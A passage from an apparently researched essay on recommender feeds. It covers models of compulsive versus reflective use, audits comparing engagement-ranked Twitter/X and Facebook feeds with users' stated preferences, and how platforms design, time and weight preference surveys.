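If the available changes make items more valuable and more lastingly interesting without making them moreish, the feed with the longest sessions is also the best one. But people often enjoy the things that grip them. Suppose that *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, with *q* still at 0.9. At *p* = 0.5 the session lasts 11 items and the user's utility is 6, compared with 5 when there is no moreishness. Past that point utility falls, and the longest session the user will accept, about 18.6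 items, again gives them zero utility. In this example, a platform would miss the best feed if it tried either to eliminate every unplanned minute or to maximise minutes.

Engagement can mislead even when impulse plays no part. A user who wants to fix a tap might watch a long series of videos when one short one would have done. With *p* = 0 throughout, ten items worth 1.5 each give a utility of 5, while twenty items worth 1.2 each give 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, then it is either more moreish or holds the user for longer with items of lower value. They also prove a partial converse, that maximising engagement gets close to the best possible result for the user if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

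An auditor would therefore want to know how moreish the content is, and could get clues from some design changes. Suppose a platform replaces one item in ten with a suggested break, which has no value or pull and doesn't change the user's interest. On the moreish feed in the table (*p* = 0.8), this raises utility from 1 to about 1.3, because it gives the reflective self more chances to leave. On the original feed, it lowers utility from 5 to about 3.9, because it only wastes the user's time. If many people leave immediately after a break, they were probably no longer there by choice. Autoplay works in the other direction, so if switching it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

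Showing more suggestions on the screen lets the reflective self make a better choice, but it also raises the chance that one of them catches the impulsive self first. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, five have a 67 per cent chance. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a platform testing for engagement will usually offer more options than is best for the user, though they also construct a case in which it offers too few.

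The most direct way to estimate moreishness is to ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model, someone who wanted 10 items and watched 14 had an overrun of 4, and since the overrun is *p*/(1 − *p*), moreishness must be 0.8. The calculation depends on the model's simplifying assumptions that items arrive independently, that their moreishness stays the same throughout the session, and that using the feed today does not affect the user's appetite tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues' evidence of habit formation counts against the last assumption, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that later work add habit formation to the model.

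### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues at Meta propose looking at when users come back. They reason that a gripping session may bring someone back within hours, but only a worthwhile one will still bring them back much later. If so, the timing of visits gives information about the reflective self's utility that session length does not.

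They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are visits:

visit rate now = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The term μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits. The sum runs over all past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. On average, a session triggers α₁ further visits through its moreishness and α₂ through its utility, and these effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂. The crucial assumption is that β₁ is larger, so the effect of moreishness fades faster. In most of the paper's simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is measured in days, 98 per cent of the effect of moreishness has gone after one day, compared with 63 per cent of the effect of utility.

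The values of α₁ and α₂ depend on what the session contained. The software represents each item as a list of numbers describing its features, and each user as two such lists, one for what they find moreish and one for what they find useful. Suppose a user tends to return an hour after watching arguments but not later in the week, while their visits after cooking lessons are spread over several days. The software would attribute the arguments' effect mainly to moreishness and the lessons' effect mainly to utility. The platform could then rank items using only the list for what the user finds useful.

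Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under this procedure, different combinations of tastes and decay rates cannot produce the same pattern of triggered visits, so the data can separate the two effects. They also prove that the usual estimation method, which picks the values that make the observed visits most probable, gives estimates that get closer to the true values as data accumulate. Both results assume that people behave as the model describes, that the two effects fade at different rates, that the content is varied enough to bring out every dimension of a user's taste, and that the feed stays fixed for at least one stretch of time. They also assume that the choice of items does not depend on when the user visited before. An ordinary feed violates this last assumption because it uses each visit to learn what to show next. A platform could satisfy it by giving some users randomly chosen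 items, as the simulations do, but those users would have a poor feed in the meantime.

All the tests used synthetic data generated by the same model that the method assumes. The estimates improved with more data, and ranking by estimated utility reached the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by moreishness and utility combined, a proxy for engagement, reached little more than half that utility once the two tastes conflicted even mildly. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the method could not separate them and got both of the user's tastes badly wrong.

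The amount of data needed is also a worry. The test of different decay rates used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions, all for one simulated user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike, which would make the numbers manageable, but these people may not want the same things on reflection.

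Even with unlimited data, the mathematics can only separate a fast influence from a slow one. Treating the slow one as utility is an assumption about people, and it can lead the method to overestimate or underestimate how much users benefit. Habit is also slow, and Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. If a habit lasts for weeks, as it did in "Digital Addiction", their method would count it as evidence that the user is getting something worthwhile. A student who returns every day for fear of missing out would also look satisfied. Conversely, someone who finds the right video, fixes the tap and doesn't come back would look dissatisfied, even though they got what they needed.

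Agarwal and colleagues expect the method to generally give better information than engagement, even if the model is only roughly right, and they cite earlier findings that utility and long-term retention go together. They don't recommend just maximising daily users. A platform could do that with sessions that leave users wanting more, so that they return before the effect of the last session has worn off. Retention as companies usually measure it combines the fast and slow influences, so a rise in retention alone would not show which had grown.

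### Is the reflective self the real one?

Both feed models measure success by the reflective self's utility. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences and the impulsive self's as an obstacle. An item shown in the second phase of a session therefore adds nothing to measured utility, even if it makes the user laugh.

Suppose that each unplanned item brings a pleasure worth 0.5, with *W* still at 1, and that the user takes this into account when deciding whether to visit. Each extra item now lowers the user's utility by 0.5 instead of 1, so the feed with *p* = 0.8 has a utility of 3, not 1. Maximising engagement still drives utility to zero, but after 20 items instead of 15. If the pleasure is worth more than 1, every unplanned item leaves the user better off, which may well be the case on a free evening. The argument against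 maximising engagement therefore holds if spontaneous pleasure has some value, but not if it is worth more than whatever the user would otherwise have done. Fudenberg and Levine's model already allows for this pleasure, because their long-run self enjoys the present as much as the short-run selves do.

A more radical objection is that there may be no true preference to find. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and then try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with correct reasoning. They argue that this approach tacitly assumes that a person is a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that removing the errors would reveal a consistent set of preferences.

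Feed users often have conflicting preferences that correct reasoning might not reconcile. Someone may want documentaries in the morning and jokes at eleven at night. They know how long the jokes will go on and how tired they will be tomorrow, and neither preference rests on a false belief or a logical error. Correct reasoning doesn't determine how much a laugh is worth compared with half an hour of sleep. If the user has no settled ranking of the two, a platform that claims to have recovered one has supplied that ranking itself. The user's morning judgement can also be flawed, since they may fill a watch list with worthy films because they don't have to sit through them yet.

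One reply is that purified preferences don't require a perfectly rational agent inside the user. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A user who wants to be asleep by midnight, knows that autoplay keeps them up, and leaves it on has attitudes that fit together badly. Recognising this doesn't require assuming an inner rational agent. But the user could make these attitudes fit in several ways, including by no longer wanting to be asleep by midnight.

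One can also accept that true preferences vary with the situation and ask which features of the situation should count. Being tired is a reason to want something light, but it is hard to see how a countdown to the next video could be a reason to want that video. This distinction preserves part of the idea that users can make mistakes, since a preference that appears only during the countdown has a weaker claim to count than one that appears whenever the user is tired. Someone still has to decide which features count, and a platform that benefits from the countdown has a conflict of interest.

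Other economists, such as Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, try to judge welfare from choices alone, using the choices people make between menus of options before temptation arrives. Gul and Pesendorfer contrast their approach with models of changing preferences, in which an economist may conclude that a cigarette tax benefits smokers who would reject it. In their own model, if the theory implies that smokers should favour the tax but smokers vote against it, the theory is wrong. For a feed, the equivalent evidence would be a user's choice, made in the morning, between two orderings of that evening's posts.

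Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give no special authority to choices made in advance. By their criterion, option A is better for a person than option B if the person never picks B when A is available. They show that, under weak assumptions, these comparisons never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the approach by arguing that it needs no assumptions about hidden objectives, which may be impossible to verify.

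Bernheim and Rangel's criterion often gives no answer. Suppose a user picks a cooking lesson over an argument every morning and the argument over the lesson every night. The criterion ranks neither above the other. If the same user picks the lesson over a badly copied version of it at any hour, the criterion ranks the lesson above the copy, and the platform can move the copy down without deciding whether the morning or night choices should count more.

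A better theory could not remove the gap. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the main division in the field to two principles. The first is that what is good for a person does not depend on the context in which they choose, and the second is that the person's own choices settle what is good for them. If a user makes one choice at breakfast and the opposite choice at bedtime, the two principles cannot both hold in full. Purification gives up some of the second, while Bernheim and Rangel limit the first to comparisons in which the person chooses the same way in every context.

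Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements that set some choices aside. If the thumbnail made the argument look like an interview, for instance, a platform could reasonably disregard the night-time clicks and rank the lesson first. If the user knew what the argument was and picked it anyway, there is no error to correct, and the platform needs another reason to rank the lesson first.

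## Comparing what a feed shows with what its users say they want

Experiments with time limits show that many people scroll for longer than they planned, but not which posts they would rather not have seen. An outsider can investigate this by comparing the posts a feed puts first with the posts its users say they want. This requires only users who will share their screen or install a browser extension, not access to the platform's code or weights.

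### How an outside audit works

1. Collect the first posts in a user's ranked feed and, at the same moment, the same number from a comparison feed, usually the newest posts from accounts the user follows.
2. Remove duplicates and shuffle the rest, so that the user cannot tell which feed a post came from.
3. Ask the user the same questions about every post, including whether they want to see posts like it.
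4. Average each user's answers for each feed, subtract one average from the other, and then average the differences across users.

Suppose a user's ranked feed is full of angry posts. If this is because the user follows angry accounts, the comparison feed will be angry too. If the ranked feed is angrier, the user may still prefer the angriest posts from those accounts, since users can't choose which of an account's posts they follow. Asking users to rate the posts tests this second explanation. If they don't rate the angrier posts higher, the ranking is probably responding to behaviour that they do not endorse when asked.

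### Twitter in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter (now X) with 806 American users. A Chrome extension collected the first ten posts of each user's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. About two posts in ten appeared in both feeds, so each person rated about 18. Some people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 usable sets of answers.

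| Average across posts | Newest first | Ranked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely") | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 SD |
| Reader's anger, same scale | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 SD |
| Share of posts hostile to the opposing political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 SD |
| Wanted by the reader, from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes") | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 SD |
| Wanted by the reader, political posts only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 SD |

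The last column is in standard deviations (SD), which here measure how much users' newest-first feeds differ from one another. By that measure the increase in anger is considerable, but the average ranked post was still well below "slightly" angry. Posts attacking the other side made up about one in 12 posts in the newest-first feeds and about one in nine in the ranked feeds.

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the ranked feed than on the newest-first one. But users rated the two feeds almost equally overall, and rated the newest-first feed higher for politics. This is evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ, but it doesn't mean that Twitter mostly showed people things they disliked. Even for the political posts that Twitter's ranking selected, a score of 0.47 is possible only if "yes" answers far outnumber "no" answers.

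The two feeds contained similar amounts of politics but showed different political posts. The anger expressed in political posts was 0.75 SD higher in the ranked feed. Ranked posts also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD), though these were reactions to single posts, not lasting changes of opinion. Milli and colleagues had expected ranked posts to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their feeds for whether people come back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

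The audit compared two whole feeds, which differed in more than the order of their posts. According to the supplement by Milli and colleagues, the ranked feed had more posts from accounts the user did not follow. Its median post had 744 likes and was 15 hours old, while the median post in the newest-first feed had 39 likes and was an hour and a half old. The averages can't show whether people objected to political posts from strangers or to the way Twitter chose among the accounts they followed.

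### A feed built from the ratings

The researchers also used the ratings to simulate a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each post 1, 0 or −1 according to the user's answer and kept the ten highest-scoring of roughly 18 posts, breaking ties at random. Nobody scrolled through this feed, and the analysis was exploratory, unlike the main comparisons, which the researchers had registered in advance.

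The simulated feed was less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, a difference that measuring only total hostility would have missed. For example, if a left-leaning reader's ten posts include one attack on the right and two on the left, replacing the two attacks on the left with recipes cuts the hostile posts from three to one but leaves hostility towards the right unchanged. Readers' feelings about either side afterwards did not differ detectably between the simulated feed and Twitter's.

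Ties strongly affected the simulation. An average score of about 0.5 means that at least half of all answers were "yes", so for many users the simulation mainly removed the posts they had rejected and chose at random among those they had approved. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile than either of the original feeds and did not show readers more of their own side. It satisfied the users' answers as well as the feed with random tie-breaking did, because a tie-break only chooses between posts with the same score. But the researchers chose this criterion without users having asked for it.

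### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people what they care about in general instead of asking them to rate posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about each of the 19 basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected their ranked "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how far expressing each value raised or lowered a followed account's post in the ranking. They considered only followed accounts, so posts from strangers cannot explain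 the result.

For each person, the researchers compared the order of the 19 values by personal importance with their order in the feed. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, −1 that they are reversed, and 0 that they are unrelated. The average correlation with people's own values was 0.30 for the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's ranking promoted. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's selection from those accounts leaned slightly the other way. This negative correlation is weak and far from a full reversal.

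The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. X promoted posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts expressing caring and dependability. The correlations seem to use one set of promotion figures for all participants. If so, the partisan gap shows that the values X promoted were closer to those Republicans hold, but it does not show that X treated each Democrat's feed differently.

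Participants did not notice the mismatch. On average, members of both parties thought the ranking was slightly aligned with their values, so asking users for a general opinion of their feed cannot replace examining the posts.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people did on X during the next 24 hours.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
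| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but often replied to argue. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of these actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies at that weight would make up about two-thirds of the total weight. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and so on.

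*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, which partly funded the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite, and only replies come close to fitting that description. The evidence about replies is also limited, since they made up only 6.8 per cent, or about 65, of the 961 labelled actions from 149 people. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the feedback loop causally.

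Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported part of this explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. Bier said that X knew this and had recently boosted predicted replies 15-fold for posts from friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That figure is his own, but if it is roughly right, X removed much of the problem by changing which behaviour it counted, without asking users anything, and the study describes a ranking that X no longer uses.

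A feed can also conflict with a user's values and still show posts the user wants. Someone who cares little about tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are arguing. People reported what mattered to them in life in the questionnaire, and what they wanted to see in the Twitter audit. The two studies support each other because both found, using different measures, that ranking by engagement departed from what people said they valued or wanted, but neither can substitute for the other.

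### When people ask for their own side

The simulated Twitter feed suggests that ranking by stated preferences can shield people from their political opponents. An earlier audit of Facebook suggests that it could have the opposite effect for race and religion, moving posts by people from other groups higher in the feed. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) reported on 662 American users who shared their screens over Zoom and rated posts by other people among the first 60 in their feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race without telling the participants. Among posts that a user wanted equally, those by people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. Among 200 users in India, the equivalent difference for religion (Hindu or Muslim) was 1.11 places.

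For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 59.9 per cent of those posts and 50.5 per cent of the first ten posts Facebook showed, but only 44.7 per cent of the ten posts users most wanted. Ranking posts by users' ratings would presumably have reduced the bias towards people's own race, though Agan and colleagues did not build such a feed.

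The researchers think the bias arises because people scroll and click quickly, and snap decisions bring out prejudices that slower ones do not. Their laboratory evidence is mixed. In one experiment, participants chose films recommended by strangers whose names signalled race and gender. Those in a hurry favoured their own group by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those with plenty of time. In a second experiment, with white men only, the preference was small and statistically insignificant in both conditions, and no larger under time pressure. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people say they consider more carefully, showed no detectable racial bias. That fits the theory, but participants had rated how well they knew each suggested person, not whether they wanted to see a post.

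Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, which could explain why reflection weakens racial favouritism but leaves political favouritism in place. This is plausible, because a friend's race has little bearing on whether their holiday photographs are worth seeing, while the political side of a post is part of its message. People who notice that they have been skipping their Black friends' posts may be ashamed of it, but they may decide to carry on skipping the other party's slogans.

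The studies also differ in ways unrelated to reflection. The Facebook users were mostly judging people they had chosen as friends, whereas many of the Twitter posts came from strangers. People may also be more willing to admit disliking the other party than to admit a racial preference.

The form of the question may also matter. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to arrange 15 news posts into a feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The participants' feeds had more reliable sources at the top than a feed sorted by total engagement, and were about as politically mixed. One participant deliberately placed Fox News next to CNN. Rating posts one at a time gives people no way to ask for balance, so a user may answer "no" to each post from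 the other side and still want some of them in the feed.

This is only weak evidence against the Twitter result. The researchers had chosen the 15 posts to include sources from both sides, and deciding what somebody else ought to read is different from choosing what to read oneself. The study also can't show how common the gap is among young adults, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who did not have one. Their test for a gap was also lenient. Participants had a minute to react to eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight others of the same kinds according to how much of each they wanted. They counted as having a gap if they had reacted to low-quality news but gave that kind of post no more than one coin, when an even split would have been 1.25 coins each.

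Epstein has a similar concern about ranking by personal values, a method developed in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). In the interview with 404 Media, Epstein called the prospect of value echo chambers "very scary", but guessed that many people would say they wanted variety if they stopped to think.

### How an audit can mislead

An audit can compare only the posts it has collected. The Twitter simulation chose ten posts from about 18, and roughly half of those 18 were there because Twitter had predicted that users would engage with them. The posts from the opposing side may therefore have been mainly its most provocative ones. A platform's pool of hundreds of candidates may well contain more civil disagreement, which users might have welcomed. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility, and it is the main reason not to treat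 their finding about political opponents as a forecast of what a real feed would do.

The Twitter survey took about half an hour, long enough for people to tire and answer carelessly, and about 15 per cent of completed surveys were discarded for failing an attention check. Because the posts were shuffled, the remaining careless answers are spread over both feeds, so they are more likely to hide a difference than to create one. A small figure such as the 0.06 SD overall preference for ranked posts could therefore be an underestimate.

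The newest-first feed used for comparison is itself partly shaped by the ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, and those who post learn what it rewards. That would make the measured difference between the feeds too small. The newest-first feed also favours whoever posts most often. On Twitter this meant news organisations, which were much more prominent in that feed than in the ranked one. If users rate the political posts in the ranked feed lower, part of the reason may be that it shows them less news.

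Who takes part in an audit, and when, also matters. In the Twitter audit, 56 per cent of participants were Democrats and 53 per cent were under 35, compared with 43 per cent and 33 per cent of frequent Twitter users in a national survey. The audit also took place at an unusual time for Twitter. Milli and colleagues found that the platform's ranking promoted the account of its new owner, Elon Musk, far more than any other. Journalists were alleging at the time that the company had altered its code to do this, which Musk denied.

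Finally, people may give answers that make them look good. Saying that one doesn't want angry posts is the respectable answer, and participants in the Twitter audit had to judge whether posts were angry or hostile in the same survey that asked whether they wanted them. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues concealed their interest in race, and none of the 50 participants they asked guessed it. A participant trying to appear unprejudiced would also have had to keep track of their ratings by race across dozens of posts. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly to avoid this problem, but that meant they were no longer asking people about their own feeds.

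A wish to look good could explain some of the lower ratings for political posts on Twitter, but it doesn't explain well why the simulated feed was one-sided. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would be unlikely to reject posts from the other side while approving attacks on it.

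## Asking users what they want on reflection

A platform can ask each of many thousands of users a single question at any time, whereas outside auditors have to ask dozens of questions of the few hundred people who agree to take part. The platform has to decide what to ask about, when to ask, how to word the question, whom to ask, and how to interpret the fact that the great majority never answer. An answer comes closer to a reflective preference if the person has the relevant facts in mind, has had time to think, and has some distance from whatever was holding their attention.

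*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes three such surveys about recommended videos. Each asked a single question with five possible answers. The surveys ran between December 2024 and January 2025 among users of a large social media platform in 18 countries.

| Short name | What users had to judge | Range of answers | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
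| Return | How likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like this | "Very unlikely" to "very likely" | 63,708 |
| Interest | How far the video matched their interests | "Not at all" to "a great deal" | 58,872 |
| Worth | Whether the video was worth their time | "Not at all" to "completely" | 76,263 |

### What to ask about

Users can easily answer a question about a video they have just seen, and the platform can use the answers directly in ranking. But questions about single videos don't capture anything that depends on the sequence. A user might find each of 40 half-minute clips worth the time and still think the 20 minutes badly spent. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that their questions leave out the rest of the session, and suggest surveys about whole sessions as a next step.

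Wider questions can catch such problems. Cunningham and colleagues reproduce a survey in which YouTube asked people whether their home page that day had contained too many clickbait videos or too few from new channels. Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users about bad experiences in the past seven days, such as bullying or misinformation. These answers can reveal a problem without identifying the posts that caused it. The broadest measures also change very little when ranking changes. A major change to Facebook's ranking in 2018 increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5 per cent.

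Users can also say what they want by topic. Someone can ask for less politics without judging every political post. But they may only want to avoid angry arguments, and a topic setting would also remove political interviews they want to keep.

A broad question, such as one about a whole session, lets people weigh more things against each other, which is much of what reflection involves, but it relies more on memory. A platform can therefore rank on answers about single videos and use answers about sessions as a check. If video ratings rise while session ratings fall, the problem is probably the length, repetition or time of day of the sessions, and better predictions about single videos will not fix it.

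### When to ask

Meta's questions appeared immediately after a video, above the feed, with a thumbnail that let the user replay it. Bakhshi and colleagues chose this timing so that people would not have to rely on memory. The drawback is that the user is still scrolling and can swipe straight to the next video.

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to judge their phone use later in the day. For a week, 17 Android users in the United States let an app capture their screens every five seconds during a sample of their phone use. Whenever they opened an app during these periods, they said why. At eight each evening, they looked through the screenshots and rated how much they regretted each session. They rated 3,946 sessions in all. Guo and colleagues reasoned that regret takes time because it involves comparing what one did with what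 one could have done. Asking later usually means relying on memory, a problem they addressed by using the screenshots to remind participants what they had done.

Participants most regretted opening an app with no specific goal, and least regretted opening one to get something done. Within social media apps, they were most likely to regret viewing recommended posts and comments. When they opened these apps to communicate with someone, they ended up mainly doing something else more than 60 per cent of the time, though they regretted those sessions only slightly more than other sessions.

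It isn't clear how long the delay has to be. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, asked 21 young adults about regret as soon as they closed a social media app, and collected 1,445 ratings in a week. Some people answered at once and others up to an hour later, and the delay had almost no correlation with regret (−0.01). But participants chose when to answer, and nobody rated the same session twice. An hour may also be too short to change anyone's mind. A platform could test this by asking users about the same session immediately and again the next day, with a control group asked only the next day, in case the first answer influences the second.

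Ahmed and colleagues also asked whether people had spent more or less time than they had intended. Their answers had a 0.48 correlation with regret, compared with 0.20 for session length. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, the effect of length halved and the effect of the gap between intended and actual time hardly changed. This supports asking about intentions instead of counting minutes, but people reported their intention and their regret on the same screen, afterward. Someone who felt bad about a session may have decided in hindsight that they had meant to keep it short. Asking for the intention when the app opens, as Guo and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

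Regret is also a poor guide to individual posts. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. scored about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point regret scale than daytime sessions of the same length. A platform that demoted whatever people regretted would therefore penalise videos for being watched during those hours, unless it compared videos seen at the same hour. People also cannot regret missing something they never knew about, so a feed that caused no regret could still leave out what its users would most like to see.

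According to Cunningham and colleagues, some platforms ask users about their last session when they start the next one. By then users have some distance from the session, and the question doesn't interrupt anything. But only people who come back see the question, so the platform gets no answers from those whom the last session drove away.

### How to word the question

Meta's three questions differ in what they would reveal about a person in conflict with themselves. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wishing not to want it, could truthfully answer "very likely" to the return question and "not at all" to the worth question. The return question asks people to predict their behaviour. Bakhshi and colleagues tested its wording in half-hour think-aloud sessions with eight Americans, who understood it as a prediction. The worth question is closer to a reflective preference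 because it makes people consider the time they give up. The interest question is about taste, and a person can be interested in something they would rather see less of.

In practice the answers overlapped. Answers to the return question correlated at 0.63 with answers to the worth question, meaning the two shared about 40 per cent of their variation, and at 0.58 with answers to the interest question. The researchers averaged each person's answers within a type of content before comparing them. Averaging usually raises correlations, so two answers about a single video would probably agree less.

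The overlap also depended on the subject. For videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself, the return answers were closer to the worth answers (0.69) than to the interest answers (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, they were closer to the interest answers (0.65) than to the worth answers (0.51). "Very likely" may therefore mean that a repair video was useful but that a celebrity video was hard to resist, and a platform that treats both answers alike will not distinguish the two.

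The choice of response options also matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that people almost always answer 4 or 5 on five-point scales, partly because being worth one's time is an easy standard to meet. YouTube has responded by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". This spreads out the answers at the top and helps to rank good videos, but someone who disliked a video has only one option.

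TikTok asks users separately whether they like a video and whether they object to it. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe one survey that offers "I like it", "I don't like it" and a neutral option, and another about whether a video is suitable for TikTok. Anyone who says it is unsuitable, or suitable only for adults, then gives a reason, such as violence, spam or lack of interest. The reasons help the platform distinguish videos that a user finds dull, which is a preference about their own feed, from videos they think nobody should see.

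A platform could include a user's viewing time in the question. For example, it could ask, "You watched 35 minutes of clips like this last week. Would you like more, fewer or about the same?" This gives users information they could hardly have worked out alone, but it might also sound like an accusation. The platform can measure how much the figure changes the answers by leaving it out for a random half of users. It can test whether guilt is responsible by adding a version that says how many other people watch as much.

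A company can also choose a survey question's wording to get the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial demotion. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey did not provide independent support for the demotions, though they may still have been right. An auditor should ask to see the wordings that a company rejected and its reasons.

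### Whom to ask

The rules for showing a survey can skew the sample even before anyone declines to answer. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this could happen at LinkedIn. In one, frequent commenters are oversampled. If LinkedIn surveyed a random 1 per cent of the people who comment on a post each day, someone who commented on one day a month would have a 1 per cent chance of being selected that month, and someone who commented on 20 days would have an 18 per cent chance. LinkedIn avoids this by considering only a member's first comment of the month.

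The second problem biases the sample in the opposite direction. To avoid bothering its members too often, LinkedIn waits at least 90 days before sending anyone the same survey again. With simple random sampling, frequent users would be surveyed early and then leave the pool, which would leave too many occasional users. LinkedIn instead divides all its members into random groups and surveys the groups in turn.

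It also matters which videos a survey asks about. Meta's surveys followed a random selection of recommendations, including ones that users had skipped. If a platform asks only about videos that people finished, it won't learn why they left the others. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), a paper about a research platform that sends out news recommendations, gives a related reason to use surveys. Many newsletter readers only look at the headlines, so their clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction.

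### Correcting for people who do not answer

Only about 0.6 per cent of the people in LinkedIn's survey of its mobile apps responded. Duan and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error:

population average − respondents' average = (1 − r)(μₙ − μᵣ)

Here r is the response rate, μᵣ is the average answer among people who responded, and μₙ is the average answer the others would have given. At a response rate of 0.6 per cent, the error is almost the whole difference between the two groups. Even a tenfold increase in the rate would reduce it by only about 5 per cent if that difference stayed the same. Sending more surveys at the same response rate would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

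The usual remedy is weighting. Suppose heavy users are 20 per cent of a platform's users but give 60 per cent of the answers.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 20% | 80% |
| Share of answers | 60% | 40% |
| Share who approve of the feed | 80% | 40% |
| Weight of each answer | 20/60 = 1/3 | 80/40 = 2 |

The raw approval rate is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 per cent. After weighting, it is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 per cent. Without the weighting, the platform could announce that most users approve of the feed, when the better estimate is just under half.

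In this example heavy users answer six times as often as light ones, a realistic ratio. Duan and colleagues found that 0.96 per cent of LinkedIn's American members actively looking for a job responded, compared with 0.16 per cent of the rest. The job-seekers also rated LinkedIn 22 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100. Weighting by job-seeking and level of activity lowered the American score by 6.5 points and the German one by 10.9, but the Indian one by only 0.6.

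Weighting reduces precision because a few answers have to stand for many people. In the example, 1,000 weighted answers are about as precise as 600 unweighted ones. The platform must also decide whether to represent users or viewing time. If heavy users do 60 per cent of the viewing, people who approve of the feed account for 64 per cent of viewing time but only 48 per cent of users. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to know whether the feed serves its users should use the second, which counts each user once.

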